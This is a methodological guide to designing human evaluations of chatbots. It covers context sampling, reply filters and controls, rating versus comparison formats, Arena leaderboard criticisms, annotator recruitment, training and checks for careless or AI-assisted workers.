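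Assigned topics can also be artificial. A student who isn't looking for an apartment has no budget or deadline, and may be happy with advice that would be useless to someone who is. Asking students to discuss something on their mind partly avoids this, because the problem is their own.

Archived threads are useful because somebody wanted an answer and other people gave one. Norlund and Stenbom could also keep their 120 threads out of the model's training data. A team testing a commercial chatbot usually can't do this, so the chatbot may have been trained on the same human reply it is compared with. Newer threads reduce this risk, but people may have used chatbots to write some of the posts.

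Logs of chatbot use are another kind of archive. *ShareChat* (2025) contains conversations with five chatbots and sorts them into the same seven topics that OpenAI uses. Such logs show what people ask but contain no human replies, so the team has to commission those. If the context includes an earlier chatbot reply, annotators may also guess that the next one comes from a chatbot.

### What filters remove

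Most of the restrictions that Norlund and Stenbom used to hide superficial cues also left out something that happens in real discussions.

| Restriction | Problem it prevents | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Human reply of at most 200 characters | Annotators spot the model because its replies are shorter | Threads where the person gave a long answer |
| Two or three posts, with a context of at most 350 tokens | The model has no room to reply | Long questions and discussions that are well under way |
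| No quotations in replies | Garbled quotations give the model away | The usual way of showing which post a reply answers |
| Model cannot write words such as "mod" | The model imitates moderators locking threads | A common type of forum post |
| Model cannot repeat any three-token sequence | The model repeats itself or the context | Legitimate repetition, such as a long product name |

The 200-character limit probably matters most. It allows roughly 30 words, so it excluded longer human replies. Those would probably have added more information, so the 83 percent of human replies that annotators found informative may understate how informative Flashback users can be. The study also never compared the model's replies with detailed explanations. The results therefore apply to brief replies near the start of a thread.

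Current chatbots have the opposite length problem. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a dataset of real conversations with language models, the median user message was 13 tokens long and the median chatbot reply was 561 tokens, or about 420 English words. Annotators could often identify such a reply as a chatbot's by its length alone, but a 200-character limit would exclude almost everything the chatbot normally writes.

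Two of the other restrictions may have made the comparison slightly unfair to people. Flashback displays posts in a single sequence, so users often quote the one they are answering, and without the quotation a good human reply could look irrelevant. Norlund and Stenbom stopped the model from imitating moderators but mention no matching filter for the human replies. Any real moderators' notes that remained would have counted as uninformative under the guideline.

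Other researchers filter in the opposite direction. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), a study of AI contributions to collaborative work, kept only English ShareChat conversations with at least eight messages and discarded stretches without a coherent topic. This suits a study of collaboration, but it removes quick questions and aimless chat, which an open-domain evaluation should include.

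A team should apply each filter to both human and chatbot replies where it can, and report how many contexts the filter removed. It can also include about 20 unfiltered contexts in the pilot. If annotators identify the chatbot much more often in these than in the filtered contexts, the main result depends heavily on the filters.

### Controls

The most useful control is a human reference reply for every context. The person and the chatbot then answer the same message, so an unusually hard question affects both.

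A team can include a deliberately weak system to check whether annotators notice bad replies. Besides the "I don't know" replies described earlier, it can use replies that people wrote to different contexts on similar subjects. These are fluent but don't fit the context shown. If annotators often rate such replies as informative, they are probably not reading the context. Their answers about human-likeness show how far they treat irrelevance as a sign of a machine.

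Replies should also look similar. Doğruöz and Skantze corrected spelling and capitalisation so that judges couldn't use them to identify the chatbot. But Blender's messages still averaged 16.4 words, against 11.6 for its human counterpart, and this may have influenced the judges. Cutting long replies short is a poor solution, because a reply that stops halfway looks broken. Asking the chatbot for a particular length is better, although the results then apply only to the chatbot with that instruction.

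Each annotator should see the items in a different random order. If all the human replies came first, annotators might judge the chatbot more harshly because they had become tired or stricter by the time they reached its replies.

No annotator should see two versions of the same thread. The published numbers for the Flashback pilot fit two designs. One group may have judged the model's replies to threads 1–60 and the human replies to threads 61–120, while the other group did the reverse. Or each group may have judged both versions of its own 60 threads. Only the first design keeps annotators from comparing the model's reply with the human reply to the same thread. In that design, a strict group also gives neither side an overall advantage, because it judges equal numbers of model and human replies.

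### Recording what produced the replies

A product name isn't enough to identify a chatbot. Chatterji and colleagues note that ChatGPT has run on a series of models since its launch, and that OpenAI sometimes updates a model or its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every message. Mendonça and colleagues gave exact versions for the three open models in their test set but identified ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude only by name and the quarter of the conversations, so nobody could now repeat that part of the test and be confident of using the same systems.

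The settings used to generate replies also affect the scores. Temperature, for example, controls how often a model chooses less likely words. If one word is four times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is 16 times as likely at 0.5 and only twice as likely at 2. Norlund and Stenbom documented their settings well. Their program kept six partial replies at a time and drew each next token from the 50 most likely, so their scores reflect both the model and this method of generating replies.

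A team should save the exact model version, the date, all prompts, the sampling settings and the raw replies, and note whether the chatbot could search the web or remember earlier conversations. It also needs a fixed rule for choosing replies, such as always taking the first one. If a researcher picks the best of five, the ratings reflect the researcher's choice as well as the chatbot's performance.

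### A worked sampling plan

Suppose a team wants to know how human-like and informative a current chatbot is in everyday English text conversations. The team uses OpenAI's topics but leaves out images and other media, and combines self-expression with the unclassified messages, which gives five groups.

The team takes opening requests from a log of chatbot use and recruits pairs of people to continue them. One person picks a request they might make themselves, and the other answers without using AI. The next step, which Doğruöz and Skantze suggested, is to cut a human conversation at some point, let the chatbot write the next message and compare it with the person's. Because the conversations are new, the chatbot can't have seen the human replies in training.

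The team keeps 12 conversations per group, 60 in total, and cuts equal numbers after one, three and five messages. It then prepares four replies to each context:

- **Usual:** the chatbot's first reply with its ordinary settings.
- **Matched:** the same chatbot's reply when told to write about as much as the person did. The team takes the first of up to five attempts that is within 20 percent of that length, or the closest if none is.
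- **Human:** the person's actual reply.
- **Misplaced:** a person's reply to a different context in the same topic group.

That makes 240 items. With three annotators per item, the team collects 720 pairs of answers, as many as in the Flashback pilot. It divides 12 annotators into four teams of three and rotates the replies within every topic group:

| Contexts | Team A | Team B | Team C | Team D |
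|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Usual | Matched | Human | Misplaced |
| 4–6 | Matched | Human | Misplaced | Usual |
| 7–9 | Human | Misplaced | Usual | Matched |
| 10–12 | Misplaced | Usual | Matched | Human |

Each annotator judges 60 items, 15 of each kind, and sees every context only once. Each row should contain one context of each length. The misplaced replies should come from another context in the same row, so nobody reads the same reply twice.

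The next table divides the September 2026 shares, two of which are approximate, by the 91 percent left after excluding media requests. The results in the last column are invented.

| Topic group | Share of use | Weight | Usual replies rated human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28% | 0.31 | 11 of 12 |
| Writing | 21% | 0.23 | 9 of 12 |
| Seeking information | 21% | 0.23 | 10 of 12 |
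| Self-expression and other | 16% | 0.18 | 6 of 12 |
| Technical help | 5% | 0.05 | 3 of 12 |

If every group counts equally, the chatbot passes on 39 of 60 replies, or 65 percent. With the weights, it scores 75 percent, mainly because its worst topic, technical help, is also the rarest. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so the team should decide which will be its main result before it sees the data.

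## Choosing between ratings, comparisons and live conversation

In the sampling plan above, annotators read prepared contexts and answer yes/no questions about one reply at a time. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but it misses faults that show up only across several replies, such as a chatbot that keeps returning to the same anecdote.

A team can have people talk to the chatbot, compare two chatbots side by side, judge a whole conversation or use a longer rating scale. Each choice affects the cost of the study, and some can change its result.

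### What each choice gains and costs

In live conversation, a chatbot's earlier messages affect the rest of the conversation, so people can notice when it forgets or repeats things. But every conversation is different, so one chatbot may get easier subjects than another. With fixed contexts, all the chatbots answer the same messages, which the team can reuse to test the next version.

Annotators who see two chatbots side by side don't have to decide what counts as a 4 out of 5, and they can spot small differences more easily. However, a forced choice produces a winner even if both replies are useless. The number of pairs also grows quickly. With n chatbots there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is six for four chatbots and 45 for ten.

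Judging every reply shows where a conversation went wrong. Judging the whole conversation is faster and captures patterns across replies, but it gives only one answer per conversation, which may depend too much on how the conversation ended.

### Five formats tested on one family of chatbots

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tested how much the format matters. They compared a version of Facebook's Blender with 2.7 billion parameters with three close relatives:

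- **Length:** the same model without its minimum reply length of 20 tokens.
- **Size:** a model with 90 million parameters and the same training data.
- **Fine-tuning:** a model of the same size that had learned only from Reddit, without further training on dialogues.

Smith and colleagues used five methods to evaluate chatbots. In the first three, crowd workers played a short persona and exchanged six messages each with a chatbot. For one of these methods, workers saw two possible replies at every turn, one from each model, and the conversation continued from the one they chose. For the other two, they talked to a single model, marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting, and rated the model from 1 to 5 at the end. The marks counted as one method and the final ratings as another. In the last two methods, workers read two finished conversations side by side. One method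 used conversations between a person and a chatbot, and the other used "self-chats", in which a model talked to itself.

In side-by-side comparisons, workers answered questions adapted from Li and colleagues about which speaker or reply they would prefer in a long conversation, which sounded more human and which was more interesting. The table shows how often they chose the main Blender model as sounding more human.

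| What workers judged | Length | Size | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two replies side by side, at each turn | 79% | 54% | 93% |
| Two human–chatbot conversations | 77% | 61% | 54% |
| Two self-chats | 83% | 55% | 61% |
| One model, each reply | 52% | 52% | 62% |
| One model, whole conversation | 59% | 66% | 73% |

The model with longer replies won easily when workers saw two replies together, but only barely when they judged one model's replies at a time. Smith and colleagues suspect that a difference in length is much more obvious side by side. In the comparison that tested fine-tuning, the main model beat the Reddit model 93 percent of the time when workers chose between replies during a conversation, but only 54 percent when they read whole conversations between other people and the chatbots. The Reddit model's replies often made little sense in context. Smith and colleagues think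 this is obvious to someone waiting for an answer to their own message, but easier to miss when reading somebody else's chat.

These explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test them. It had only one pair of models for each kind of difference, and Smith and colleagues say that many more pairs would be needed to support a general rule.

The way Smith and colleagues calculated the percentages also makes some of the gaps look larger. For the side-by-side replies, they ignored the first turn and counted which model won more of the remaining five. When individual replies are counted instead, the main model won 68 percent in the length comparison and 84 percent in the fine-tuning comparison. A model with a 68 percent chance of winning each of five independent choices will win at least three of them 81 percent of the time, so counting by conversation raises the figure without adding information.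 They got the 52 percent by drawing ratings of the two models at random and counting how often the main model's were higher, not by comparing the models directly. In the last four turns, workers marked 72 percent of the main model's replies as human-like, against 66 percent for the version with shorter replies.

Smith and colleagues chose these calculations because they separated the models best. They left out the first turn partly because greetings are hard to judge. The main model seldom answered "Hi!" with a greeting, and it won only 29 percent of first replies on humanness against the small model. A pilot is a good place to discover such problems, but a team should decide how to calculate the results before the main study.

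People who use a chatbot normally see one reply, so the small difference in the single-model format may be closer to their experience. A higher win rate doesn't make the side-by-side format more accurate. But if the team only wants to know whether a change to the chatbot had any effect, side-by-side replies are more likely to show it.

The single-model format can also show that both chatbots are poor. Workers marked 70 percent of the main model's replies as human-like but only 44 percent as interesting, and a win rate could not have shown this. The format was also cheaper. Rating two models on all three questions took about 8.8 hours of work (4.4 per model), while comparing their replies side by side took about 17 hours (5.7 per question). However, these are the hours the researchers paid for, and the formats didn't give equally precise results.

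The main weakness of single-model scores was that they depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because different workers were available. Smith and colleagues therefore collected the scores for all four models at the same time. The final ratings also depended more on later replies than on earlier ones.

### Asking about specific behaviour

A rating of 2 out of 5 for consistency doesn't show what the chatbot did wrong. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, proposed asking narrower questions about every reply, such as whether it contradicts something the chatbot said earlier or ignores what the user just said. Their method, ABC-Eval, began with 16 such yes/no labels, which they had revised over several rounds of piloting.

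To test ABC-Eval, 46 students held 400 conversations with four chatbots, averaging about 30 messages each. Paid annotators who had not taken part then judged the conversations with ABC-Eval and three more common methods: rating every reply from 1 to 5, rating whole conversations from 1 to 5, and comparing pairs of whole conversations. Each of these three methods covered the same eight qualities, including informativeness.

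A second annotator judged 100 of the conversations. Annotators agreed more on most of the ABC-Eval labels than on most of the ratings and comparisons. For each question, Finch and colleagues also counted how many of the six pairs of chatbots differed significantly at the 5 percent level. The last column gives each method's average count per question.

| Method | Median time | Pairs told apart, out of six |
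|---|---|---|
| Yes/no behaviour labels for each reply | 25.6 minutes per conversation | 3.31 |
| Ratings of each reply | 19.9 minutes per conversation | 3.25 |
| Ratings of whole conversations | 2.8 minutes per conversation | 2.25 |
| Comparisons of whole conversations | 4.4 minutes per pair | 0.75 |

By this average, behaviour labels were no more sensitive than ratings of each reply, but sensitivity varied a lot between labels. The label for false facts separated all six pairs of chatbots, while the label for insulting or hateful replies separated none because the chatbots almost never wrote any. Finch and colleagues later dropped some of the labels, which cut the time to 15.2 minutes. On informativeness, ratings of each reply separated four pairs, ratings of whole conversations separated two, and comparisons separated one.

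The test put comparisons at a disadvantage because it gave them much less annotation time than ratings of individual replies. It used 32 conversations per chatbot, or 32 comparisons per pair of chatbots, which took about 2.3 hours. Rating every reply in the 64 conversations took about 21 hours, enough time to make nine times as many comparisons. Each chatbot's 32 conversations also contain roughly 480 of its replies. Replies in the same conversation tend to share faults, so if the significance tests treated them as independent, they made the methods that judge each reply look more sensitive than they are.

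This may be why comparisons did so much worse here than in the study by Smith and colleagues, who collected an average of 324 judgements for each comparison of whole conversations. Their conversations were also less than half as long, which made them easier to compare. Both studies used chatbots from 2022 or earlier, and Finch and colleagues used annotators from only one company.

A team with only one or two questions can judge every reply in far less time. The 19.9 minutes covered eight separate passes through a conversation, so asking about informativeness alone would take around 2.5 minutes. Rare faults take more work to study because annotators must label many replies to find a few cases. If a current chatbot contradicts itself in 1 percent of its replies, annotators will find about five cases in 480 replies.

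### Which scale to use

Annotators can give more information on a longer scale. If they would rate most of one chatbot's replies 4 and most of another's 5, a yes/no question may not show the difference. But they have to agree on what the numbers mean.

In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) asked four groups of 40 crowd workers to judge the readability and coherence of replies in 50 Reddit conversations. One group used a scale from 1 to 6, and another ranked the replies from best to worst. The other two used magnitude estimation, scoring each reply relative to a human reference reply. The researchers gave the reference a value of 100 for one group and a value from an automatic metric for the other.

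The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when most of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies, and close to 0 when it comes from disagreement among the workers. Magnitude estimation with a reference of 100 was much more reliable than the other methods. Braggaar, Tomas and colleagues (2022), in *A reproduction study of methods for evaluating dialogue system output*, then repeated the experiment with new participants. The table shows the consistency results, with readability listed before coherence.

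| Scale | Reliability, 2019 | Reliability, 2022 | Average time, 2019 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0.75, 0.83 | 0.90, 0.94 | 33 and 58 minutes |
| Relative to 100 | 0.95, 0.92 | 0.89, 0.90 | 43 and 55 minutes |
| Relative to an automatic score | 0.83, 0.81 | 0.91, 0.90 | 43 and 49 minutes |
| Ranking | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.83, 0.87 | 33 and 49 minutes |

When Braggaar and colleagues repeated the 2019 study in 2022, magnitude estimation no longer had an advantage over the six-point scale, and only the weak result for ranking held up. In the group with a reference of 100, the correlation between readability and coherence scores was 0.79 in 2019, which suggested that workers barely distinguished the two, but only 0.06 in 2022. Braggaar and colleagues couldn't reproduce how the original researchers converted their raw scores, which may explain some of the differences.

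So there is little reason to choose an unusual scale in the hope of more reliable answers. Neither study tested yes/no questions, or questions about human-likeness or informativeness. A team that can't decide between a yes/no question and a five-point scale could give each version to half of its pilot annotators. If those using the five-point scale rarely choose the middle points, yes/no is enough.

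### Public voting on current models

The best-known comparison of current chatbots is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena. On this public website, anyone can write a message, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena had counted more than five million votes by February 2026. It turns them into a score for each model, using a method in which the gap between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other:

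chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

The best models now have very similar scores. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of the ranking for 16–22 November, puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1,503. By the formula, Gemini would win about 53 percent of the votes between them. A study would need around 1,600 votes to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that preference. The models ranked seventh to tenth are at most two points apart, and detecting a two-point gap would take more than 200,000 votes. With 100 votes, a pilot can reliably detect only a preference of about 64 to 36 or stronger.

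Rankings of such similar models are fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 0.003 percent of votes can change the order at the top. Arena now gives the best and worst rank each model could have, given the uncertainty in the scores.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made a more serious criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, where they found that some large companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had also each received about a fifth of the Arena data, which they could use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Several of the researchers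 worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that every developer could test several versions under rules it had published in March 2024. It also pointed out that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge instead of human votes. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points, and said this advantage disappears as new votes come in.

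A gain on ArenaHard may indeed not carry over to human votes, but 11 points would have been enough to lift the seventh model to third place in the November 2026 ranking, at least for a while. New votes correct only for luck, so a version that a company tailors to voters' tastes will keep winning. The experimental version of Llama 4 that reached second place gave longer and more engaging answers than the one Meta released to the public, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

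The site has since adopted some of the critics' proposals. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers may still test several unreleased versions, but a score based on such tests counts as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. The site also keeps a public list of retired models.

Annotators in a small study may also favour long or neatly formatted replies, even though no companies are competing for first place. In 2024, LMSYS, which then ran the site, introduced a ranking that adjusts for answer length and for headings, bold text and lists. A pilot has too few votes to estimate such an adjustment well, so the length-matched replies in the sampling plan are more practical. Adjusting for length can also overcorrect, because a longer reply may contain more information.

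Voting can work on a smaller scale too. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a Basque campaign that attracted about 1,680 participants in 14 days. They voted separately on content and language, because some models still wrote poor Basque. If their two votes conflicted, they also voted on which answer was better overall. A Swedish team could hold separate votes on human-likeness and informativeness in the same way.

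### Comparisons after a longer conversation

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) criticises preference leaderboards for measuring how persuasive answers are to typical users, rather than how well models perform over many turns in tasks with real consequences. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, addressed part of this problem by requiring at least three turns before people could vote. Their 23,404 participants in the US and UK chose their own topics and compared 28 models, two at a time. The median conversation had six turns, and the task took about 15 minutes. The study paid £9 an hour, or about £2.25 per comparison.

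Petrova and colleagues sent each message to both models at once because they feared that separate conversations would drift too far apart to compare. But a participant can't respond naturally to both models if one asks about their budget and the other about their family. In Smith and colleagues' format, both models continue from the winning reply, so the losing model has to continue from a reply it didn't write. A pilot can show which of these problems bothers people more.

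The share of ties depended greatly on the question. Only 10 percent of answers were ties when participants were asked to choose an overall winner, but 65 percent were ties on trust, ethics and safety, probably because few of the conversations touched on these subjects. A study with more ties needs more comparisons. Detecting a preference of 65 to 35 takes about 85 answers that aren't ties, which means around 95 comparisons if 10 percent are ties and 240 if 65 percent are. A pilot should therefore allow ties and count them separately for each question.

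### Standards that change over time

Arena voters can also say that both answers are bad, which is an absolute judgement rather than a comparison. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that voters became harsher over time. They analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month. But among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

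Chen and colleagues also found the rise among returning voters, whom they tracked by network address, so newcomers can't explain all of it. It remained after they controlled for the language and difficulty of the prompts. Better models probably caused it by raising people's expectations.

If annotators' standards rose as fast as those of Arena voters, an unchanged chatbot could score about 10 points lower in a main study run six months after the pilot. The team can check for this by mixing some saved pilot replies into the main study. Chen and colleagues tested a similar correction, using votes on other unchanged models to estimate how much standards had shifted each month. It reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

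### Matching the format to the question

| Question | Suitable format | What to watch for in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Would readers take a reply for a person's? | Fixed contexts, one reply at a time, yes/no, with human replies mixed in | Annotators recognise the chatbot by its length or formatting |
| Does a reply add information? | Fixed contexts, one reply at a time, yes/no or a short scale | Nearly every reply passes |
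| Did a change to the chatbot have any effect? | Two replies to the same context side by side, with ties allowed | Annotators pick the longer reply, or most answers are ties |
| Does the chatbot contradict or repeat itself? | Live conversations, then yes/no labels for each reply | The fault is too rare to count |
| How human does it seem over a whole conversation? | Live conversation with one rating at the end | Ratings depend mainly on the last few messages |
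| Which of several similar chatbots do people prefer? | Many side-by-side comparisons with one overall question | The main study would need more votes than the team can afford |
| Has the chatbot improved since an earlier study? | Old and new replies in the same study, in random order | Scores for the old replies have changed |

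## Choosing, training and checking annotators

Norlund and Stenbom found that 68 percent of their model's replies seemed human, but this result depends on the judgement of six people as well as the quality of the model. Other annotators, or the same six with clearer instructions, might have answered differently.

### Whose judgement the study needs

Annotators represent some larger group, and a team should decide which one before recruiting anybody. For a chatbot on a forum such as Flashback, the best judges are probably the forum's own users, because somebody who has never visited it could only guess what they would write. For general-purpose chatbots, the natural choice is a mix of their users. If the claim is about whether the public would take the chatbot for a person, the sample should include people who don't use chatbots.

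Experts are well suited to judging answers to questions that have a correct answer. A maths teacher would see at once that a reply suggesting multiplying both sides by cos(a) doesn't help. But if most forum readers would miss the mistake, a panel of maths teachers would underestimate how informative those readers find the reply.

Developers are often the easiest people to recruit. They can test the interface, but they know the typical faults of chatbots and may want their own to do well.

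Two groups of annotators can rank chatbots similarly but give them different scores. Ji and colleagues describe an Amazon competition in which both Amazon employees and ordinary users rated chatbots from 1 to 5. The groups' scores correlated at 0.93, but the employees' average was 20 percent lower. Convenient annotators may therefore be good enough for a team that only wants to rank chatbots, but a team that wants to report a percentage needs annotators who represent the people whose opinions it is reporting.

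### Four groups judge the same conversations

Finch, Finch and Choi (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, had four groups judge conversations from the ABC-Eval study:

- 46 students, who judged the conversations they had just had
- 8 other students from the same university, who only read the conversations
- 32 crowd workers from the annotation company SurgeHQ, who also only read them
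- 3 developers of a different chatbot, who did the same

Everyone rated and compared conversations on that study's eight qualities. The first group and the crowd workers rated all 400 conversations, the student readers rated 228, and the developers rated 177.

Different groups seldom gave the same conversation the same rating. Krippendorff's alpha between groups rarely passed 0.5 and was lowest for informativeness, where it averaged 0.02 across the six pairs of groups, compared with roughly 0.2 to 0.33 for the other seven qualities. Yet alpha for informativeness was 0.41 between two crowd workers rating the same conversation, and the same between two developers. Each group may have had its own fairly consistent idea of what "unique and non-generic information" meant, although the developers' figure comes from 25 conversations.

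To see whether these disagreements changed the comparison between chatbots, Finch and colleagues calculated an effect size for each pair of chatbots. For ratings, this is the difference between the two average ratings divided by the standard deviation. Among the groups other than the developers, effect sizes for ratings rarely differed by more than 0.2. That is close to what chance would produce, since two groups with identical standards, each rating 100 conversations per chatbot, would differ by about 0.15 on average. Side-by-side choices varied more between groups.

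The developers' effect sizes differed from those of other groups by more than 0.4 on many qualities. The developers saw bigger differences between the chatbots than other groups did, perhaps because they gave more extreme ratings. There were only three developers, so one or two unusual raters could have caused much of this. Still, Finch and colleagues advise against using developers to find out what laypeople think, and following that advice has little downside.

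The choice of annotators can also depend on who can be recruited. The researchers easily found 46 students to chat with the bots, but several attempts to recruit students who would only read conversations produced eight. In the original ABC-Eval study, Finch and colleagues gave students, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and SurgeHQ workers two weeks to label five conversations. Only the SurgeHQ workers finished, because too few students took part and too few Mechanical Turk workers passed the training. But the SurgeHQ workers earned about $20 an hour, twice as much as the others, so the trial doesn't show that they were better suited to the work.

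### How the ABC-Eval team revised its task

The designers of ABC-Eval invited 14 students to pilot its yes/no labels over four rounds, and reported agreement for three of them.

| Round | Annotators | Labels per task | Conversations | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 students | 4 to 9 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 1 | The 4 graduate students only | 4 to 9 | 2 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 5 students | 1 to 4 | 6 | 0.49 |
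| 2 | The 4 graduate students only | 1 to 4 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4 undergraduates | 1 to 4 | 6 | 0.43 |
| 3 | Undergraduates who passed the screening | 1 to 4 | 6 | 0.45 |

After the first round, annotators complained that they had too many labels to keep in mind. The team split the work into smaller tasks, and alpha rose from 0.18 to 0.49. But most annotators in the second round were graduate students, while the first round had a more even mix. Among graduate students alone, alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.50, about a third of the apparent improvement.

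Even the remaining gain is uncertain. The 0.39 comes from two conversations, and one confusing conversation could have lowered it. The team also used new conversations in each round, so the second set may have been easier. Splitting the tasks was still sensible because the annotators had explained what was wrong, and in a pilot this small, their comments are better evidence than the change in alpha.

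The team then reviewed the annotators' recurring mistakes and wrote a training session for each task. For each session, the team listed the cases that should and shouldn't count, then rewrote three conversations to cover them. After each conversation, annotators saw every answer of theirs that differed from the team's, with an explanation. The third conversation also served as a test. For most tasks, annotators passed if they made mistakes on fewer than three of the chatbot's messages.

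The instructions made similar distinctions. If someone says that a friend took them to the aquarium, the reply "Your friend sounds annoying" counts as antisocial. Replying "You're crazy" to someone who thinks pizza is the best food does not, because it is probably just a way of disagreeing.

In the third round, alpha rose from 0.43 to 0.45 with screening, but Finch and colleagues said the pilot was too small to tell whether this difference was meaningful. Annotators improved during training and said it helped, but it added to their workload.

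Training annotators with an answer key works well when the researchers can defend the key, as they can for whether a chatbot contradicted itself or whether an annotator followed the rule about unfamiliar facts. They can't defend a key for whether a reply seemed human to the annotator. If they correct those answers, agreement may rise because annotators have learned the researchers' taste. Telling annotators which practice replies came from the chatbot teaches them to recognise that chatbot, so they no longer represent ordinary readers.

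### Using a bad chatbot to find careless workers

Training doesn't stop people from clicking at random to get paid. To detect this, Ji and colleagues hid a deliberately bad chatbot among the ones they were testing. Each worker held six conversations in random order, typing at least ten messages in each. Five were with ordinary chatbots and one was with the bad chatbot, which picked replies at random from unrelated dialogues and then replaced some of the words, producing replies such as "I teach meet you, sorryy elementary school."

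After each conversation, the worker rated seven statements on a 0–100 scale. Ji and colleagues kept a worker's data only if the worker had rated the bad chatbot significantly lower than the others (p < 0.05). In the first run, 173 of 249 workers passed (69.5 percent). In the second run, which used the same set-up, 139 of 248 passed (56.0 percent).

A more common check, including an item that deserves a high score, misses workers who give everything a high score. The bad chatbot catches them, and because this check compares each worker's ratings only with that worker's other ratings, it doesn't penalise unusual opinions. It can still reject careful workers. Even the best ordinary model averaged only about 52 out of 100 in the first run, so some people may honestly have found all six chatbots terrible. Chatbots of 2026 are so much better that almost anyone who glanced at the screen would notice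 the bad one's nonsense. The misplaced human replies in the sampling plan are a more demanding test because they are fluent.

An annotator who calls 12 of 15 human replies informative but only 5 of 15 misplaced replies informative would pass a significance test at the 5 percent level. If the gap is smaller, such as 11 against 5, the team should look at the annotator's answers before excluding that person.

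Ji and colleagues paid $0.99 for six conversations of about 6.7 minutes each, or roughly $1.50 an hour. A team should pay far more. Low pay may be one reason so many workers failed, although the study didn't test this.

### Why averages can repeat when people disagree

Some workers are stricter than others, so Ji and colleagues standardised each person's ratings before averaging them:

standardised score = (rating − the worker's average rating) ÷ the worker's standard deviation

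If one worker's ratings average 70 and another's average 40, both with a standard deviation of 10, standardising turns an 80 from the first and a 50 from the second into the same score, 1. This works only if workers judge similar material, because a worker who got five poor chatbots would have the same standardised average, zero, as one who got five good ones. Standardised scores also don't show whether the chatbots are good overall, so they suit rankings better than claims such as "most people found it human-like".

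The models' overall scores in the two runs correlated at 0.969, but individual workers agreed much less. Among workers who passed the check, the ratings of any two who had rated the same chatbots most often correlated at 0.6 to 0.7. Many of these workers had also chosen different topics.

Averages can be this stable because individual errors partly cancel. Suppose a single rating typically misses a chatbot's long-run average by 25 points, in either direction. If the errors are independent, an average of n ratings is typically off by 25 ÷ √n points. That is about 14 points with three ratings, 7 with 12 and 2.5 with 100. After filtering, Ji and colleagues had an average of 107 conversations per model in the first run and 84 in the second. For the same reason, a pilot's estimate of a chatbot's overall pass rate can be much more accurate than its rating of any one reply.

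The 0.969 correlation is also partly due to how much the ten models differed. The same six models took the top six places in both runs, and among those six the correlation falls to 0.82. Ji and colleagues also tested each pair of models for a significant difference at the 5 percent level, and the two runs gave the same result for 82 percent of pairs. A team comparing two similar chatbots therefore shouldn't expect near-perfect repeatability.

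Averaging doesn't remove errors that all workers make in the same direction. If workers give every chatbot with long replies an extra 10 points, an average of a million ratings still contains those 10 points. Repeating the study with the same questions on the same platform would reproduce the error, and the correlation between runs would still be high. The correlation of 0.969 is therefore evidence that the overall score is reliable, but not that it is valid. The overall score also averages all seven statements, so it doesn't measure human-likeness alone.

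### When annotators use AI

Ji and colleagues recruited their workers on Mechanical Turk. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the site has since lost favour to platforms with better quality controls, such as Prolific. Annotators can now also use a chatbot to produce their answers. This is especially serious for a study of human-likeness, because the ratings would no longer show what people find human-like.

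Researchers disagree about how much AI threatens online surveys. In 2025 Sean Westwood built a program that could answer surveys by itself and argued that a coherent answer no longer shows that a person wrote it, according to the abstract reproduced in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that he and others had overstated the danger and mixed up distinct risks. A program that completes a whole study is indeed a different problem from a person who occasionally asks a chatbot for help.

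Fully automated respondents seem rare on most platforms. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), a study of 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, found that automated agents made up 11 to 16 percent of its Mechanical Turk samples and 1 percent or less of the others. Most of these agents behaved more like traditional bots than like language models. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform mattered several times as much as the automated agents did. The lead author works for Prolific, which could benefit from this result.

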